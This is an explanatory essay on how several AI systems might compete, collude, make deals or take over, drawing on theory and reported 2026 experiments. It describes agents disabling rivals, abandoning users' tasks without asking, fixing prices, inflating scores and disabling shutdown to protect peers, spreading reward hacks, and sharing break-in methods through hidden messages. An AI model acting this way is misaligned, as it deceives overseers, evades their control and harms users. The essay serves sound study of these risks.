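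AI systems can get in each other's way even if their goals aren't opposed. Grace imagines one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be cubes. A world of red cubes could satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the agents are probably at odds.

Rivalry between AI systems could be good or bad for people. Suppose two misaligned systems each hold 45 per cent of the world's strength, and people hold the other 10 per cent.

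- The systems might check each other. If one attacked people, it would use up strength and expose itself to the other, so both might leave people alone without caring about them.
- One system might ally with people. Together they would have 55 per cent against 45, so people could ask a lot for their help, as a small party can when no large party has a majority.
- The systems might collude against people, who would then face 90 per cent of the world's strength with 10.

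### A lead large enough to dominate

People can play rival AI systems off against each other only if such rivals exist. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an AI system with a lead big enough for complete world domination, which he called a decisive strategic advantage, could become a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order.

Whether one system gets that far ahead depends on the size of its lead and how fast AI is improving. Suppose the best system is six months ahead of the next, and both improve at the same rate. If abilities double every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable, and if they double every week, about 67 million times. Real abilities don't fit on a single scale, and the leader would still have to turn its thinking into weapons or factories. But the example explains why people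 who expect very fast improvement often expect a single winner.

The blogger xuenay (2016) points out that a company could also pull ahead by keeping a non-obvious breakthrough secret, but wonders how often this has happened outside small fields. Containment, which means keeping a powerful system cut off from the outside world, could instead give other projects time to catch up.

In a multipolar world, a system that planned a takeover would have to expect resistance from opponents it couldn't easily outwit, which would lower its chance of success. But competition also gives a system less reason to spare people, since doing so might make it fall behind in a close race.

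### People as makers of rivals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would matter to a superintelligence mainly because they had built one and could build another. The second one might want the same resources and be able to fight for them.

The argument by itself gives a system a reason to control what people build, but not a reason to kill them. Guarding a few laboratories and chip factories might be enough at first, but the task would grow if building AI took fewer chips. If the number needed fell by two-thirds every year, a project that took 100,000 chips would take about 400 after five years, and the system would have to inspect ordinary offices. It might then find it simpler to remove people than to watch them. Even slight concern for people might stop the system from doing this, though *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the book's online supplement,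 holds that AI is unlikely to have even that.

The argument also holds only if a newcomer could catch up. A rival that started twenty years behind a system already running the world's industry might be no more dangerous to it than an armed rebel. People would therefore threaten a system most while its lead was short.

In a multipolar world, every AI system could build new rivals, as humans could, so removing people wouldn't remove the danger. The existing systems might instead agree to keep out newcomers, including any built by human laboratories, even if they distrusted one another. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies throughout the Cold War, but they cooperated on the 1968 treaty meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

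### Would other AI systems stop a defector?

Some people think a world with many AI systems would be safer, because systems with something to lose would act together against any that broke the rules. On this view, the more capable everyone else is, the more capable a system must be to take over the world. The first army with guns may conquer its neighbours, but guns give no advantage once everybody has them. Among a hundred equally capable AI systems, one that tried to seize power would face 99 others that wanted to keep their property and contracts.

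Thiessen, in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, doubts that an AI police force would protect anyone, because attack may be easier than defence. An AI system guarding a house would have to monitor and control a much larger area, possibly the whole world, since an attacker might cut off the electricity or destroy the guard's processor with a laser. A police force with that much control could be as dangerous as the system it was meant to stop.

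Each system might also leave the work to the others. Suppose it takes 20 units of effort to stop a defector, or about 0.2 from each of the 99 systems, and each would lose 5 if the defector succeeded. All of them would be better off if everyone helped. But if one system's help raises the chance of stopping the defector by only 1 percentage point, that system gains an expected 0.05 from helping, which is less than the 0.2 units of effort it puts in. It would do better to stay out unless the others could punish it for doing so.

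AI systems might keep the peace among themselves while dividing up what people own, since even a reliable police force protects only the order its members care about. European governments did something similar in 1884 and 1885, when they met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, partly to avoid fighting one another over it. They invited no African rulers. People would be safer if the same courts and property laws covered both humans and AI systems, because a system that cheated a person would then also look untrustworthy to other systems.

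### An AI system's own control problem

An AI system that seeks more power may have to create something that could take its power away. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models this with an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, an example from Bostrom.

In his model, a stronger agent can take everything that a weaker agent owns, at no cost. People's strengths range from 0 to 1, and the AI system starts at 0. It can raise its strength to y by spending c(y), and then take what everyone weaker holds. If f(s) is what a person of strength s holds, the system chooses y to make this as large as possible:

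∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

Suppose people hold 100 units, spread evenly across strengths from 0 to 1. If reaching strength y uses 40y² units, every increase in strength brings in more than it uses, so the system goes to 1, takes all 100 units, and has 60 left for paperclips. If reaching y uses 100y² units, the system stops at 0.5, where it has taken 50 units and used 25, and it leaves the stronger half of humanity alone.

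Gans then assumes that an AI system can improve itself only by switching on other AI systems with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes a system specialised in gaining power. This specialist would have its own goal, seek more resources than the paperclip system has, and become stronger than it. The paperclip system would then face the same loss of control that people worry about with AI.

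A specialist whose only goal was power would use everything it had to get more and give nothing back. The paperclip system would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It can safely use research specialists, because they don't gather power and have the same reason not to switch on a system that does. The paperclip system therefore stays weak and has to trade for its metal, which leaves people no worse off.

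The paperclip system might try to give the specialist a better goal, such as collecting resources and handing them over. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished. If it thought it might still be needed, it would stay on and keep gathering power, using resources that could have become paperclips.

Gans has no such answer for a system that can improve itself without becoming a different agent. He accepts that the danger returns if the system can gain power while keeping its original goal.

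Current AI systems fit his assumptions badly, because one general model can write software, do research and look for security flaws. A system might not need a specialist with a different goal if it could use copies of itself. Whether the copies would share its goal depends partly on what the goal is about. A system that aims to increase the number of paperclips in the world would share that goal with its copy, but if each aims to increase its own bank balance, they could become competitors.

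The model also has only one AI system, and competition would weaken the restraint that Gans describes. Suppose the paperclip system can earn 10 units by trade, or switch on a specialist that brings in 60 if it stays loyal and leaves nothing if it doesn't. Switching on the specialist is worthwhile if the chance of loyalty is above 1 in 6. If there is also an even chance that a rival will take everything from a system that holds back, trading is worth only 5 on average, and a chance of loyalty above 1 in 12 is enough.

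### Three copies and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed one another's programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

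Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never reached a settlement. In some runs, though, Mythos models locked the others out before making a truce, so more capable models weren't simply more peaceful.

Being copies therefore wasn't enough to make them share a goal. But Anthropic had given them tasks that couldn't all succeed, while a misaligned system would presumably give its copies compatible tasks. xuenay guesses that AI systems are most likely to share goals when the same actor creates them all, which is still reasonable as long as that actor also gives them the same job.

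In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies settled the dispute with a contest to see which programming language made the program perform best. The copy working in Rust expected to win, and reasoned privately that it should avoid appearing to choose a test that favoured it. The losers accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them, and none of the copies asked their users first.

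### Deals between machines

That truce held because the losers chose to honour it. Rivals with more at stake face the commitment problem, which AI systems might be able to solve by reading each other's code.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described how this could work. In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, each side is tempted to attack, but both get 3,000 if neither attacks and only 1,000 if both do. Suppose each side submits a program to make its choice, and each program can read the other before choosing. If both submit a program that holds back when the other program is identical to itself and attacks otherwise, both hold back and get 3,000. If one side submits a different program in order to attack, the other program detects the mismatch and attacks too, so the cheat gets only 1,000. Neither side can gain by cheating, even though they meet only once and no court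 enforces the deal.

Exact matching is fragile, because two programs that differed by a single comma would fight. Later researchers designed programs that hold back if they can prove that the other will. But these methods suit short programs whose behaviour follows clearly from their text. A modern AI system consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can yet reliably work out from them what the system will do. More capable systems might learn to read one another's weights, but each would still have to show that it was running the code it had revealed, that it had no hidden computers running something else, and that it wouldn't change the code later. Checking this would be difficult, as it is when inspectors search a country for hidden missiles.

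Two AI systems might also merge by building one successor that serves both their goals. Suppose one system's goal is to make paperclips and the other's is to make stamps. Together they have 100 units of resources, a war would destroy 20, and the paperclip system would win with probability 0.6. If they fight, the paperclip system can expect 48 units and the stamp system 32. A successor that spent 60 units on paperclips and 40 on stamps would be better for both.

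Two AIs that agreed to merge into a single successor would have to define its goal carefully. If it valued a paperclip at 0.6 and a stamp at 0.4, and both took the same resources to make, it would make only paperclips. So their agreement would also have to specify how to divide resources between the two products. Grace's two agents would find it easier to merge, because their successor could satisfy both by making red cubes.

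Both systems would also need to be sure that the successor had the goal they agreed on. Gans's paperclip system has the same problem with its specialist. If advanced AI systems don't know how to give a new system the right goal, they can't safely merge either.

Yudkowsky worries that AI systems will become good enough at such deals that a balance of power among them won't protect people. The blog Bayesian Investor describes the feared outcome as a world in which AI systems keep one another in check but treat people as "an unchecked government that has little need for humans" would. People could join the deals only if they had something to offer and could prove that they would keep their side.

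### Prices and shared budgets

Today's AI systems can collude without reading each other's code. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each paying a wholesale price of 10 and aiming to maximise its own profit. Competition should push prices down towards 10, because buyers go to the cheapest seller. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

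Sellers can collude in this way out of self-interest, without any loyalty to each other. Suppose three sellers charge 20, and each sells ten items a round for a profit of 100. A seller that undercut the others by a penny would make almost 300 once, but a price war might then leave it with nothing. It does better to keep the price up if it expects to sell for more than three rounds. Human sellers collude for the same reason, so the experiment isn't evidence of a special bond between AI systems. But if AI systems did most of the selling in an economy, people would pay the higher prices.

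When agents share a resource, they often manage it badly. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested 77 scenarios in which several users' requests competed for a scarce resource. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while a team with one agent per researcher achieved 30 per cent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 and 12 per cent.

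Some agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission. Agents running on OpenAI's models and the Chinese model Qwen did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those running on Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times and those on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so interfering sometimes got more valuable work done.

As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. This is a reason to doubt that a hundred AI systems would police a defector, because larger groups may leave even urgent work undone. But these agents were managing a budget, not facing an attack, and adding a team leader improved the results at every team size.

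Very similar agents can also fail by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment with groups of nine identical agents. With one model, Sol, giving each agent a different number raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. The different numbers probably helped the agents spread out.

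Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that more sophisticated agents can share a resource better or worse than less sophisticated ones, depending on how much of it there is per agent.

### Models that protect other models

AI systems can guard people against other AI systems only if they are willing to report those systems. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models in scenarios where doing an assigned task honestly would lead to another model being shut down. For example, a model might have to grade the other model's work or manage the server that held its weights. Nobody told the models to protect each other, but all eight sometimes did, by inflating scores, disabling shutdown mechanisms or copying weights to another server.

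Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. It also disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31 per cent of the time when it knew of another model, compared with 1 per cent when it didn't.

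A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, gives reason to doubt that these results show AI systems taking sides against people. It confirmed the direction of the effect in five models, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. A further test with four models replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI system.

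Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team didn't know why the models behaved this way. Whatever the cause, a model that inflates another model's scores is a bad choice to monitor it.

### Cheating that spreads

AI systems can also join in rule-breaking without any agreement to do so. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

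| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| No cheating neighbour, in a network of 256 agents | 2% |
| At least one cheating neighbour, in a network of 256 agents | 44% |

Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172, but 59 of 172 agents that had seen a cheat, almost always one marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 others followed when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The type of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So AI systems could restrain one another if enough of them objected early, and using a mixture of models might help.

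Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use. The agents were copying a way past a broken test, which is much less serious than joining an attack on people. In the networks, the cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

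Other agents may also work around one that objects. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks where business goals conflicted with ethics. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, when some agents refused to help with a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and finished it without them.

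Something similar happened outside the laboratory in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents used file names as a hidden message board to share ways to break in. One agent reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing it. There is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. Anderson adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually willing to join in.

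Training agents to resist pressure from other agents might help, but it can also make them treat other agents worse. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated competition between AI-run businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training Claude to withstand hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.
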